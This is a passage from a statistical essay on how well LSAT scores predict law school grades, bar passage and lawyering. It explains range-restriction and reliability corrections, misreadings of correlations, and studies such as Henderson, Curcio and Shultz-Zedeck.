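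Sturm and Guinier are therefore right that scores predict individual performance poorly, that small score differences mean little, and that cut-offs exclude many capable people. But Brogden's calculation shows why their squared correlations don't make a test useless for choosing among many applicants. It doesn't show whether first-year grades are the right thing to maximise, or whether the gain justifies excluding people the school could have taught.

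### Two misreadings of LSAC's figures

Cline, Burton and Bridgeman (2009) warn in *A Note on Presenting What Predictive Validity Numbers Mean* that readers are likely to misinterpret correlations and percentages of variance when they see nothing else. Two of LSAC's figures are easy to misread this way.

LSAC's *LSAT Validity* gives a correlation of 0.40 between average LSAT scores and first-year grades, and 0.60 after adjusting for the narrower range of scores among enrolled students. In *The LSAT and Its Lack of Relevance to Lawyering*, Spencer (2023) restated the larger figure as a "predictive validity of 60%" and interpreted it to mean that scores match students' performance "60% of the time".

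A correlation should not be read as the percentage of predictions a test gets right. A test with a correlation of zero would put half of all pairs of students in the right order, while a correlation of 0.60 would do so for about 70 pairs in 100 and explain 36 percent of the variance. A test that ordered about 60 percent of pairs correctly would have a correlation of only about 0.31. Don Zhang describes a similar mistake in *Lost in Translation Visually Communicating Validity Evidence*, an article from SIOP, a professional society for psychologists who study work. A director of human resources complained that most selection methods predict "only about 50%" because he or she had mistaken a correlation of 0.50 for a percentage.

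The "proportional contributions" of the LSAT and undergraduate GPA must add up to 100 percent, however weakly the two together predict first-year grades. The LSAT's 59 percent is therefore not its share of all the variance in those grades. LSAC makes this second misreading easy by describing the figure as a "percent of variance in predicting" first-year grades.

LSAC may have calculated the 59 percent from the weights of the two predictors in its formula, rather than from the variance they explain together. With correlations of 0.40 for the LSAT and 0.26 for GPA, and little overlap between them, the LSAT's share of the explained variance would be about 70 percent. The published figure is closer to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.26), or 61 percent.

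### Ranking many candidates and guaranteeing one

A school that fills 200 places from a large pool can benefit from using LSAT scores even if many individual forecasts are wrong, because the students it selects will do better on average. With only a few candidates, that gain may not appear. In the class of five students described earlier, the correlation was also 0.38, but the two with the highest LSAT scores, Paul and Ines, had first-year averages of 2.9 and 3.1. Their mean was 3.0, the same as the class mean.

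Other decisions require confidence that a particular candidate will meet a standard. A law firm may need a lawyer who can handle a case alone, and a hospital may need to know that an AI system won't fail too often before installing it. An above-average candidate isn't necessarily good enough for either.

Suppose the standard is an above-average first-year grade, and a school wants to be 95 percent sure that a student will meet it. The student's predicted grade must then be at least 1.645 times the standard deviation of the scatter above the mean. The LSAT score required, in standard deviations above the mean, is:

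1.645 × √(1 − *r*²) / *r* = 1.645 × 0.925 / 0.38 ≈ 4.0

Only about one student in 30,000 scores that high. If the standard were much easier, so that 95 percent of students met it, the school could be 95 percent sure that a student would meet it without seeing the student's test score, because its confidence would come from the pass rate alone.

The next table repeats the calculations for other correlations. The last column gives the share of students whose scores are high enough for the school to be 95 percent sure they will earn an above-average grade.

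| Correlation | Explained variance | Reduction in typical error | Pairs in the right order | Average grade of top tenth by score | Students with 95% assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% | 2% | 56% | +0.35 SD | Practically none |
| 0.38 | 14% | 7.5% | 62% | +0.67 SD | 1 in 30,000 |
| 0.60 | 36% | 20% | 70% | +1.05 SD | 1 in 70 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 56% | 86% | +1.58 SD | 1 in 5 |

Low explained variance weakens guarantees about individual students far more than it weakens rankings. When the correlation between scores and grades falls from 0.90 to 0.38, the top tenth of scorers keep about two-fifths of their advantage in grades, but the share of students who the school can be 95 percent sure will earn above-average grades drops from one in five to one in 30,000.

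## How selecting students changes the observed correlation

LSAC's correlation of 0.42 between average LSAT scores and first-year grades covers only students who enrolled, but admissions offices use the scores to choose among all applicants. Most of a school's applicants never get a grade there, so LSAC has to estimate the correlation for the whole applicant pool. It does this by correcting for restriction of range, the narrowing of scores that selection causes. For a typical school, the estimate is about 0.60, which means LSAT scores would explain 36 percent of the variance in grades instead of 18 percent.

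### Why the correlation falls

A school that selects by LSAT score ends up with students whose scores are close together. These small differences in scores go with small differences in grades, but grades also depend on study habits, health and luck with exam questions, which vary as much as they did before selection. The scores therefore account for a smaller share of the differences in grades, even if each extra LSAT point still goes with the same improvement in grades. The same happens in any group chosen for high scores, including a list of leading AI models.

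*Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) describes 5,000 simulated cases in which test scores and later performance had a correlation of 0.60. Among the half with the highest scores, the correlation was only 0.398, and scores explained 16 percent of the variance in performance instead of 36 percent. The straight line that best predicted performance from scores did not change.

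The correlation falls more steeply in a simulation with LSAT scores. AccessLex's *Understanding the Impact of Range Restriction on LSAT Correlation Studies* simulates 5,000 students with a mean score of 150 and a correlation of 0.45 between scores and first-year grades. If a school admits only those who scored at least 155, the correlation drops to 0.19. If it also loses everyone above 165 to other schools, the correlation drops to 0.14.

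Selection explains only part of that drop. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 to 10 points and the relation were a straight line, the correlation among students with at least 155 would have been about 0.25. AccessLex also found a flatter line in the selected group, so the relation in its data probably flattens at high scores, perhaps because no simulated student could have a grade average above 4.00.

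Selection can also make the better of two predictors look worse. Dunbar and Linn calculated what happens when an employer hires by a test that correlates 0.50 with performance, and a researcher compares it with another measure that correlates 0.45. If the employer hires the top half, the correlations among those hired are 0.33 for the test and 0.35 for the other measure. If it hires the top 5 percent, they are 0.21 and 0.30. Similarly, if a researcher compares the LSAT with a new measure that schools haven't yet used for admission, the students' results will probably favour the new measure.

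### Correcting for the narrower range

The usual correction estimates what the correlation would be if students' scores were as spread out as applicants' scores. Let *r* be the correlation among students, and let *u* be the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of students' scores. If we measure grades in units of their standard deviation among students, the grades predicted from students' scores have a standard deviation of *r*, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²).

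Applicants' scores vary *u* times as much. If the same line applies to them, their predicted grades have a standard deviation of *ru*. If the scatter is also the same, the variance of all their grades is 1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*². The correlation among applicants is the standard deviation of the predicted grades divided by the standard deviation of all the grades:

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

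Suppose students' scores at one school have a standard deviation of 4 points and applicants' scores have one of 6.48, so that *u* is 1.62. For LSAC's correlation of 0.42, the formula gives:

*r*′ = (0.42 × 1.62) / √(1 − 0.176 + 0.463) = 0.680 / 1.134 ≈ 0.60

The formula raises 0.38, the correlation with students' highest scores, to about 0.55, so the explained variance rises from 14 percent to about 31 percent. The value of 1.62 is only an illustration, chosen because it turns 0.42 into LSAC's 0.60. LSAC itself uses a multivariate version of the formula, which corrects for selection on LSAT scores and college grades together.

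The higher correlation doesn't make the forecast for any one applicant more precise. If students' first-year averages have a standard deviation of 0.40 grade points and the correlation is 0.42, the typical error is 0.40 × √(1 − 0.42²), or about 0.36. Applicants' averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.45, and with a correlation of 0.60 the typical error would be 0.45 × √(1 − 0.60²), also about 0.36. LSAT scores explain a larger share of the variance among applicants because applicants' averages vary more.

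A school should use the corrected correlation to estimate how much it gains by choosing high scorers from its applicant pool, and the uncorrected one to judge how well LSAT scores distinguish between students already in the class.

### LSAC's estimates for applicants

For 2025, LSAC reports mean corrected correlations with first-year grades of 0.60 for average LSAT scores, 0.59 for highest LSAT scores and 0.42 for undergraduate GPA. Average LSAT scores and GPA together have a correlation of 0.66, so they would explain about 44 percent of the variance in first-year grades among applicants. The corrected LSAT correlation ranges from 0.36 to 0.79 across schools, and the middle half of schools fall between 0.56 and 0.65. The yearly mean has stayed between 0.56 and 0.61 since 2016.

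LSAC corrects each school's correlation to estimate what it would be among all of that school's applicants. People tend to apply where they have some chance of admission, so even a school's applicants have a narrower range of scores than everyone who takes the LSAT, and so the 0.60 does not estimate the correlation among all test takers.

The schools' results suggest that restriction of range affects real correlations as well as simulated ones. In another LSAC report, *Predictive Validity of the LSAT*, Stilwell, Dalessandro and Reese (2011) examined 170 schools and found that the spread of LSAT scores within each school accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in schools' correlations. Schools with a wider range of scores tended to have higher correlations, as the formula predicts.

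A table in LSAC's summary gives a standard deviation of 5.38 for average LSAT scores in 2025. This seems to be the standard deviation of school averages, but readers could easily mistake it for the students' standard deviation in the formula, especially since a graph labels it as the standard deviation for first-year classes. The table's minimum of 144.76 and maximum of 169.59 look like the lowest and highest school averages. A similar table in the 2016 report by Anthony and colleagues has a footnote saying that its LSAT values are averages calculated within each school.

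The 5.38 therefore appears to measure how much school averages differ from one another, not how much students' scores differ within a class. That makes it unsuitable for calculating *u*, which requires the standard deviations of students' scores and applicants' scores at the same school. LSAC's summary gives neither. The mistake also undermines the summary's argument that a rising standard deviation shows students' scores aren't bunching at the top of the scale, because school averages can move apart while the scores within each school bunch together.

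### Why LSAT scores and college grades look unrelated

Among applicants, LSAT scores and undergraduate GPA have a mean correlation of 0.25, so people with high scores tend to have better college grades. Among students who enrol, the mean correlation falls to −0.05, because schools often admit people who make up for a weakness in one measure with strength in the other.

A hypothetical law school has nine applicants, one for each combination of three LSAT scores (150, 155 and 160) and three GPAs (3.2, 3.5 and 3.8), so the correlation between scores and GPAs is zero. The school treats 5 LSAT points as equal to 0.3 of GPA and admits anyone at least as strong overall as an applicant with a 155 and a 3.5. An applicant with a 150 therefore needs a GPA of 3.8, while one with a 160 needs only a 3.2.

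Six of the nine applicants qualify, and among them the correlation between LSAT scores and college grades is −0.5. Admitting only these applicants creates a trade-off between scores and grades that did not exist among all nine. If the strongest of the six, with a score of 160 and a GPA of 3.8, goes to a more selective school, the correlation among the remaining five is about −0.8.

This trade-off hides some of the LSAT's predictive value. Students with high scores tend to do better in law school, but if many of them got in despite low college grades, those weaker grades offset part of their advantage. In the 2014 study, Anthony and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.36 between LSAT scores and first-year grades at the 93 schools where LSAT scores and college GPA were negatively correlated. The mean was 0.43 at the 54 schools where the correlation between LSAT scores and college GPA was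 between 0 and 0.2, and 0.51 at the four schools where that correlation was higher.

The trade-off also explains why LSAC needs the multivariate correction. The correction would produce roughly LSAC's 2025 means if the standard deviation of LSAT scores were 1.41 times as large among applicants as among students, and that of GPAs about 1.27 times as large. This is approximate because it treats the means as if they described a single school. With *u* at 1.41, the one-variable formula would raise 0.42 to only about 0.55. The rest of the increase to 0.60 comes from the positive correlation between applicants' LSAT scores and college grades, since applicants with high scores also tend to have college records that predict good law school grades.

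The correction raises the correlation with first-year grades by 0.18 for both the LSAT and undergraduate GPA. The LSAT remains the stronger predictor, but the share of variance in first-year grades that GPA explains rises from about 6 percent to about 18 percent. A school that looked only at its own students' results would badly underestimate how well college grades predict first-year grades.

### When the correction goes wrong

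The correction assumes that the line relating scores to grades stays straight outside the range of scores a school admits, and that grades scatter around it equally at every score. A school can check both assumptions among its own students by plotting their grades against their scores, but not among applicants with much lower scores, because it has no grades for those applicants.

The correction formula underestimates the correlation if the line relating grades to LSAT scores is flatter among the high scorers a school admits than across all applicants. It tends to overestimate the correlation if the line is steeper among high scorers, or if their grades scatter less around it. In law school, the cap on grades may both flatten the line for the best students and reduce their scatter, which would push the estimate in opposite directions.

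In *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, Gross and Fleischman (1983) used the LSAT to introduce the problem but tested the formula on 913 schoolchildren. They had results for every child, so they knew the true correlations. They built six data sets in which the relation was curved, the scatter was uneven, or both. They selected between 20 and 90 percent of the children from each set by one test, another, or a combination, and applied the formula to those selected.

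When selection didn't depend only on the test being studied, the error was at most 14 percent if 90 percent of the children remained, but as high as 37 percent if 70 percent remained. The corrected correlation was still consistently closer to the true value than the uncorrected one in five of the six data sets. In the sixth, the line grew steeper and the scatter around it shrank as scores rose. The formula applied the strong relation among high scorers to everyone else and produced large overestimates, so leaving the correlation uncorrected was nearly always better.

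Real selection usually depends on more than one test, so the one-variable correction tends to be too small. Dunbar and Linn simulated an employer that selects the top half of applicants by an overall rating that correlated 0.90 with the test. Selection lowered the correlation between the test and performance from 0.60 to 0.414. The one-variable formula raised it only to 0.540, because the test was not the sole basis for selection. A correction that included the overall rating raised it to 0.590.

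Law schools also read essays and references, which LSAC's correction does not include. Stilwell and colleagues point out that the few low scorers whom schools admit are not typical of the low scorers they reject, because the school has seen other evidence that they will do well. If that evidence is accurate, these students earn better grades than other applicants with the same scores would. Their higher grades flatten the line relating scores to grades, so the LSAT appears less predictive than it is across the applicant pool.

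Linn, Harnisch and Dunbar (1981), in *Corrections for range restriction*, tested the one-variable formula on more than 700 studies of how well tests predicted later outcomes. If the formula fully corrected for the narrower range of scores, corrected correlations should be similar in studies with wide and narrow ranges. They were still higher in studies with wider ranges, although the difference was smaller than before correction. Linn and colleagues concluded that the corrected correlation is usually better than the raw one but still likely to be too low.

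The correction is also less useful when a test predicts poorly. In *An empirical study of the accuracy of corrections for restriction in range*, corrected correlations were always more accurate than raw ones when the true correlation was between 0.60 and 0.80, but no more accurate when it was between 0.10 and 0.25. LSAC's estimate of 0.60 is at the bottom of the range where the correction worked best.

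The correction also magnifies chance errors. In Dunbar and Linn's example, a sample of 100 people has an observed correlation of 0.34 and a *u* of 1.6, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.50. The correction raises the standard error from 0.088 to 0.110, and the researcher would need another 58 people to recover the lost precision. This matters less for LSAC, which typically has several hundred students at each school.

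### The dispute over employment tests

Industrial psychologists have recently argued about whether they have corrected too much for selection. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe how their work the previous year lowered the estimated correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance from 0.51 to 0.31, which reduced the explained variance from 26 to about 10 percent. They accepted the correction formulas but objected to the values of *u* that researchers put into them.

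In a predictive study, an employer tests applicants and later measures the performance of those it hires, so a researcher can calculate *u*. In a concurrent study, the employer tests people who already work there, and the researcher usually has no applicant scores. Earlier reviews applied an average *u* from predictive studies to every study, although about 80 percent were concurrent. Sackett and colleagues argue that this made the corrected correlations much too high. Employers had chosen most of the workers in concurrent studies by other means, such as interviews, which would have narrowed the range of their scores on the new test only slightly. Sackett and colleagues recommend making no correction without a sound basis for estimating *u*.

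In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) reply that missing information about applicants doesn't mean their scores had the same range as employees' scores. They cite earlier reviews in which predictive and concurrent studies produced similar correlations, which suggests a similar degree of restriction. For cognitive ability tests, they report that the standard deviation of employees' scores is typically about 0.7 times that of applicants' scores, equivalent to a *u* of about 1.4. When the applicants' standard deviation is missing, they would estimate it from national data on job applicants, reduced somewhat because applicants for a single job vary less.

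Sackett and colleagues accept that range restriction can matter in concurrent studies, but only in unusual conditions. In their calculations, it mattered only when the new test correlated above 0.70 with whatever the employer originally used for hiring and the employer had hired no more than a tenth of applicants. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, is more sceptical of corrections and calls the use of corrected correlations for selection "a dubious practice".

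LSAC has the scores of each school's applicants, so unlike most of these researchers, it can measure the restriction directly instead of using an average from elsewhere. Law schools also use the LSAT to select students. The main objection to the employment figures therefore doesn't apply to LSAC's corrected correlation of 0.60. LSAC still has to assume that the same relation holds for applicants whom schools rejected. The correlation among applicants is probably well above 0.42, but the second decimal place of the corrected figure is unreliable.

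### How noisy grades lower the correlation

First-year grades are an imperfect measure of how much law students have learned. Two professors may mark the same exam differently, and a student may be ill on exam day or have revised the right topic by luck. LSAT scores can't predict this random variation, which lowers their correlation with grades at every school, even those that admit a wide range of students.

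Psychometricians correct for the noise by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the grades' consistency, which is how closely two equivalent sets of grades for the same students would agree. Suppose the consistency of first-year averages is 0.80 (an assumption for this example, not a measurement):

0.42 / √0.80 ≈ 0.47

Applying the range correction with *u* = 1.62 then gives a correlation of about 0.65 for applicants, or 43 percent of the variance. LSAC's figure of 0.60 is corrected only for range.

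Noise in the LSAT matters less. According to LSAC's *The Law School Admission Test*, the exam's consistency is above 0.90, so removing all of its noise would raise 0.42 to at most about 0.44. Schools couldn't benefit from that improvement anyway, because they have to judge applicants by the scores they actually get.

The consistency of grades also helps explain why the correlation differs between schools. Linn, Harnisch and Dunbar (1981), in *Validity Generalization and Situational Specificity*, analysed 726 studies of the LSAT and first-year grades. Up to 70 percent of the variation in the correlations came from chance and from differences in the spread of LSAT scores and the consistency of grades. They estimated that the average true correlation was 0.54, somewhat below LSAC's current figure for applicants, and that about 90 percent of the true correlations were above 0.45.

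These corrections depend heavily on the assumed consistency of the ratings. Sackett and colleagues first used a value of 0.60 for ratings of job performance. Newer research suggested 0.46 for managers, so they raised their estimate for assessment centres from 0.29 to 0.33, although neither the assessment centres nor the managers' ratings had changed. Assessment centres test candidates with simulated work tasks.

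Correcting for noisy grades makes sense if a school wants to know how well LSAT scores predict what students learn, but not if it wants to predict the grades themselves, which include the noise. The correction also removes only random error. If timed exams consistently favour fast typists, for example, the correction won't remove that advantage.

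## Studies of what the LSAT predicts beyond first-year grades

Law schools care about first-year grades partly because they hope the grades show who will become a good lawyer. If the grades mostly reflect skill at taking exams, a test could predict them very well and still predict competence as a lawyer poorly.

We also can't work out how well the LSAT predicts competence from how well it predicts grades. Suppose LSAT scores have a correlation of 0.40 with first-year grades, and first-year grades have a correlation of 0.50 with competence in practice. If grades were the only link between scores and competence, the correlation between those two would be 0.40 × 0.50, or 0.20. But there may be other links, and the two known figures only limit the third to:

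(0.40 × 0.50) ± √((1 − 0.40²)(1 − 0.50²)) = 0.20 ± 0.79

That allows anything from −0.59 to 0.99, so researchers have to measure later outcomes directly. They have done so for later grades, practical courses, legal work and the bar exam, which most graduates must pass to practise law.

### Timed exams, take-home exams and papers

The LSAT and most first-year exams are timed. Psychologists generally find little or no correlation between test-taking speed and reasoning ability. LSAC designed the LSAT to measure reasoning, but if time pressure also affects scores, fast students have an advantage on both the LSAT and their exams. In *The LSAT, Law School Exams and Meritocracy*, Henderson (2004) looked for this effect in the grades of 379 graduates of an elite national law school and 604 graduates of a regional one.

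Henderson analyzed grades on in-class exams, take-home exams and papers separately. In-class exams usually lasted about three hours. Students typically had eight hours for a take-home exam at the national school and 24 hours at the regional one. The table gives the correlations with grades over all three years.

| Type of assessment | National school: LSAT | National school: undergraduate GPA | Regional school: LSAT | Regional school: undergraduate GPA |
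|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-class exams | 0.265 | 0.296 | 0.453 | 0.323 |
| Take-home exams | 0.148 | 0.231 | 0.182 | 0.191 |
| Papers | 0.057 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.333 |

At the national school, LSAT scores explained 7 percent of the variance in grades on in-class exams, 2 percent on take-home exams and 0.3 percent on papers. At the regional school, the figures were 21, 3 and 8 percent.

Noise may account for some of the difference. Students at the national school had about 18 in-class exam grades each but only six for papers, and an average of six grades is noisier than an average of 18. Noisy grades lower every predictor's correlation in the same proportion, so undergraduate GPA can be used to estimate the effect. At the national school, GPA's correlation was about a third lower for papers than for in-class exams. A drop of that size would have left the LSAT's correlation with papers at about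 0.17, but it was only 0.057. At the regional school, GPA predicted papers slightly better than in-class exams, so noise doesn't explain why the LSAT predicted papers worse there.

Henderson appears to have counted every grade as a separate case when testing these differences, although each student contributed many grades. If we count students instead, the gap between in-class exams and papers is still too large to attribute to chance at both schools, but the gap between take-home exams and papers at the national school could be due to chance.

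The 0.285 correlation for papers at the regional school comes largely from first-year legal writing, which made up 44 percent of the credits students earned through papers. LSAT scores correlated at 0.347 with grades in that course, but only at 0.106 with grades in second-year legal writing and 0.124 with grades on papers in seminars and electives. Henderson suggests that first-year writing assignments resemble exams because students get credit for spotting the legal issues in a made-up case.

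Henderson also tested the role of speed by comparing long and short in-class essay exams at the national school. The LSAT's correlation with grades was 0.270 when the exam paper ran to at least five pages and 0.190 when it was shorter. The correlation for undergraduate GPA hardly changed. These results fit the theory that speed matters, but a longer exam paper also requires more of the close reading that the LSAT tests. Henderson never measured speed directly, so the evidence that the type of assessment matters is stronger than the evidence that speed is the reason. These students also took an older LSAT that included logic games, the most rushed part of the test according to one popular study guide.

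Henderson's larger concern is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Three-hour exams are supposed to measure skills that lawyers need, but a lawyer may have ten days to write a brief while also dealing with other clients, and no client could rely on the kind of answer that students produce in three hours. Some professors defend the time pressure because lawyers have deadlines too, and Henderson accepts that efficiency matters. Take-home exams and papers still seem closer to lawyers' work, although Henderson has no data on practising lawyers to confirm this.

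### Practical courses and later years

Law schools usually assess doctrinal courses, such as contracts and torts, with timed exams. Experiential courses teach practical skills, such as drafting documents and interviewing clients, and some place students in clinics where they help real clients. *Measuring Law Student Success from Admissions Through Bar Passage* (Curcio, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of course using records of 2,440 students who entered Georgia State University College of Law or City University of New York (CUNY) Law School between 2009 and 2015.

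| Grades | CUNY: LSAT | CUNY: undergraduate GPA | Georgia State: LSAT | Georgia State: undergraduate GPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctrinal courses | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| First-year experiential courses | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Later doctrinal courses | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Later experiential courses | 0.15 | 0.14 | – | – |
| First-year average | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
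| Average at graduation | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

In the first year, LSAT scores predicted experiential grades much less well than doctrinal grades at both schools. Undergraduate GPA predicted the two about equally well, so noisy grading is unlikely to be the main reason. The results from CUNY's later courses are harder to interpret because the correlations for both predictors fell by roughly half. The average grade in the later experiential courses was 3.70 out of 4, which left little room to distinguish good students from excellent ones. Georgia State has no comparable figure because only two or three students in each group of 12 received an A in its later practical course, and the rest received a mark of satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

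Curcio and colleagues report that LSAT scores explained only 2 percent of the variance in first-year averages at Georgia State. This is probably a mistake, because the correlation they report, 0.22, implies about 5 percent. Five percent also fits much better with their finding that undergraduate GPA explained only 4 percent by itself and 10 percent together with LSAT scores. Even 5 percent is far below the national average.

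LSAT scores predicted students' averages at graduation about as well as they predicted first-year averages. At Henderson's two schools, the correlation fell only slightly when all three years were included, from 0.230 to 0.194 at one and from 0.488 to 0.446 at the other. A three-year average includes the first-year grades, so the two correlations were bound to be similar. But at Pennsylvania, where Guinier and colleagues looked at each year separately, LSAT scores explained more of the variance in third-year grades than in first-year grades.

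Kinsler (2001), in *The LSAT Myth*, studied the classes that graduated from Marquette University Law School in 1998 and 1999, each with about 140 students. The correlations between LSAT scores and three-year grade averages were 0.192 and 0.179, so the scores explained less than 4 percent of the variance. Undergraduate GPA was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.349 and 0.267. Kinsler argued that the LSAT loses predictive power after the first year, when hard work matters more. But Kinsler compared Marquette's three-year correlations with a national median correlation of 0.39 for first-year grades, and the LSAT may have been a weak predictor at Marquette from the start.

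Marquette's admissions policy could have contributed to the low correlations. The school gave LSAT scores 65 percent of the weight in an admission formula that was often the only basis for its decisions, which would have narrowed the range of scores among admitted students. In the class of 1998, the middle half of students scored between about 152 and 158. The study also left out the few students who transferred or failed.

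Kinsler's summary calls the LSAT "a valid predictor for less than 20% of students", but this mistakes a correlation of 0.19 for a percentage of people. Kinsler also found that 29 percent of students in the top quarter for LSAT scores graduated in the top quarter of their class in 1998, and 33 percent did in 1999, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. A correlation of 0.19 would produce about 33 percent, so these counts restate the correlation and aren't separate evidence.

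### The bar exam

Passing the bar exam matters more to a graduate's career than any one grade, but the exam is much like the LSAT and law school exams. It is also timed and typically combines multiple-choice questions with essays. LSAC advises schools to use LSAT scores only to predict performance in law school, but according to Curcio and colleagues, the National Conference of Bar Examiners recommends using them to identify students who may fail the bar.

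The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Predicting Bar Exam Success Using LSAT Scores and Law School Performance* (2016) summarises a Texas Tech study which found that LSAT scores predicted success on the Texas bar exam, while undergraduate GPA did not. Curcio and colleagues found the same pattern at CUNY and Georgia State, and also found no relationship between grades in experiential courses and passing the bar. If those courses prepare students well for legal work, this finding is a reason to doubt the bar exam as a measure of competence.

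Once students have law school grades, LSAT scores add little to predictions of who will pass. At CUNY, LSAT scores alone explained about 13 percent of the variation in bar results, doctrinal grades explained 29 percent, and the two together explained 31 percent. At Georgia State, the figures were 11, 28 and 30 percent. (These percentages are approximations of explained variance for pass-or-fail outcomes, and Curcio and colleagues advise treating them with great caution.)

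Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how much of a predictor's effect passes through something measured in between. The results from Georgia State can illustrate the method. Each extra LSAT point went with a first-year average about 0.03 higher. Among students with the same LSAT score, each extra point of first-year average added 2.67 to the logarithm of the odds of passing the bar. The effect of one LSAT point that passes through grades is therefore:

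0.03 × 2.67 ≈ 0.08

Among students with the same first-year average, each LSAT point still added 0.17 directly. Another 0.08 came through first-year grades, about a third of the total of 0.25.

AccessLex's *Predicting Bar Success* (2024) found a much larger share, using data from nearly 20,000 graduates of 39 law schools. First-year grades accounted for 73 percent of the LSAT's predictive effect on passing the bar at the first attempt, and 81 percent of undergraduate GPA's. A lower share is to be expected at Georgia State, where LSAT scores were only weakly related to first-year grades, so less of the LSAT's effect could pass through those grades.

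Applicants don't have any law school grades yet, so at admission a school can use the LSAT's whole predictive effect for bar results, including the 73 percent that is mediated by first-year grades. Once a student has finished the first year, the school can look at those grades instead, and the LSAT score adds little to the prediction.

*Predicting Bar Success* also concludes that using admission scores to predict bar passage understates how much law schools do to prepare students. This may be true, but mediation alone can't establish it. First-year grades reflect both what students learned at the school and the reasoning and exam skills they brought with them. Those skills could produce high LSAT scores, high grades and a pass on the bar exam even if the school taught nothing that helped with the exam.

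*It's Not Where You Start, It's How You Finish* (Taylor, Scott and Jackson, 2021) provides somewhat better evidence that what happens during law school matters. Students whose grades improved were more likely to pass the bar, especially if they had struggled in their first semester. The effects of LSAT scores and undergraduate GPA were "quite modest". But students who improve may be the ones who prepare hardest for the bar, so we can't tell how much of their higher pass rate comes from the teaching.

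### Ratings of lawyers at work

In *Identification, Development and Validation of Predictors for Successful Lawyering* (2009), Marjorie Shultz, a law professor, and Sheldon Zedeck, a psychologist, point out that law schools choose applicants mainly by academic measures, though only a small fraction of law graduates become academics. They set out to find what makes a lawyer effective. More than 2,000 people took part across the project, including lawyers, students, judges and clients. From interviews and focus groups, the researchers identified 26 "effectiveness factors", such as analysis and reasoning, writing, negotiation, listening, diligence and stress management.

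About 1,100 graduates of two California law schools, Berkeley and Hastings, then took a set of new tests and let the researchers see their academic records. According to the California Bar Journal, they had graduated between 1975 and 2006, and the researchers asked each of them to name two colleagues and two supervisors who could rate their work. The lawyers also rated themselves, and the project collected about 4,000 evaluations in all.

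*Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness*, by Shultz and Zedeck, reports a correlation of 0.424 between LSAT scores and first-year grades, close to the national figure. But LSAT scores predicted only eight of the 26 factors of lawyer effectiveness. The highest correlation was 0.15, which explains about 2 percent of the variance, and two of the eight correlations were negative. An index that combined LSAT scores with undergraduate GPA did little better. Its correlations were 0.17 with writing, 0.11 with analysis and reasoning, and 0.07 with legal research, all skills that seem close to what law schools teach.

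Two of the new tests predicted 24 of the 26 factors. In one, people answered questions about their past experiences, and the correlations were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. In the other, they answered questions about how they would handle difficult situations at work, and the correlations ranged from about 0.1 to the low 0.2s. Neither test predicted law school grades better than the LSAT did.

The comparison favoured the new tests, because the lawyers took them at about the time of the ratings, while some had taken the LSAT decades earlier. The LSAT was also at a disadvantage because law schools had used it to select these people, which restricted the range of their scores. A writer in National Review similarly objected that the study compared people with very high LSAT scores to people with extremely high ones, so it couldn't justify abandoning the test. The writer also doubted that personality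 tests would work in real admissions, because an applicant can easily pretend to be an optimist. The study didn't test whether applicants would do this, since the lawyers' answers had no consequences for them.

### Careers of Michigan graduates

In *Michigan's Minority Graduates in Practice*, Lempert, Chambers and Adams (2000) looked at careers instead of ratings. In 1997 and 1998, they sent a questionnaire to 2,144 people who graduated from the University of Michigan Law School between 1970 and 1996. They included every black, Latino and Native American graduate they could find, and samples of other graduates. About 51 percent of the minority graduates and 62 percent of the white graduates replied.

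An index of LSAT scores and undergraduate GPA predicted the graduates' law school grades but not their income, career satisfaction or service to the community. Minority graduates had entered with lower LSAT scores and college grades on average, but they did as well as white graduates on all three measures. Law school grades also explained relatively little of the graduates' later success, so the LSAT's imperfect prediction of grades is not the only reason the index failed to predict these outcomes.

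Because so many graduates didn't reply, the survey could have missed the least successful ones. Lempert and colleagues checked this using school records and directories of lawyers. They found current jobs for 70 percent of the minority graduates who hadn't replied and 73 percent of the white graduates who hadn't. Many of these jobs were at large firms, where pay is high. Graduates who didn't reply had law school grades about 0.1 lower than those who did, on a scale from 2.0 to 4.5. These checks make a large bias unlikely, although a job title doesn't show how well someone does the job.

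Michigan had at least ten applicants for every place, so the study can't show how rejected applicants would have fared. But Michigan did not admit students by scores and grades alone, and most of the minority graduates would not have got in if it had. The range of scores was therefore probably wider than at an equally selective school that relied only on numbers. When Lempert, Chambers and Adams (2018) reissued the study, they added a reply to critics and cautioned that the results may not apply to less selective law schools.

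A more serious limitation is that the outcomes don't directly measure legal skill. A skilled public defender may earn much less than a mediocre corporate lawyer, and a lawyer can be happy in a job without being good at it. The study is good evidence that LSAT scores didn't determine which Michigan graduates had successful careers, but much weaker evidence about whether high scorers gave better legal advice.

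### How much poor measurement could explain

In these studies, LSAT scores generally predict outcomes less well as the outcomes become less like an exam. They predict grades on timed exams best, and grades on papers and in practical courses less well. They also help predict bar results, but have little or no relationship with most measures of legal work. This decline may be partly because good work is hard to measure, which is also a problem in trials of AI systems with real users.

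Shultz and Zedeck's results allow a rough estimate. Restriction of range can't explain most of the difference between 0.424 for grades and 0.15 for the best-predicted factor, because the same two schools had selected the people behind both figures. Noisy ratings are a better candidate. Suppose the ratings had a consistency of 0.50, which is within the range that researchers have used for ratings of job performance. Correcting for the noise gives:

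0.15 / √0.50 ≈ 0.21

This closes only about a fifth of the gap. The correlation would reach 0.424 only if the consistency of the ratings were (0.15/0.424)², or about 0.13, which would mean that nearly nine-tenths of the variation between lawyers' ratings was noise. That is hard to believe, because the new tests succeeded in predicting the same ratings.

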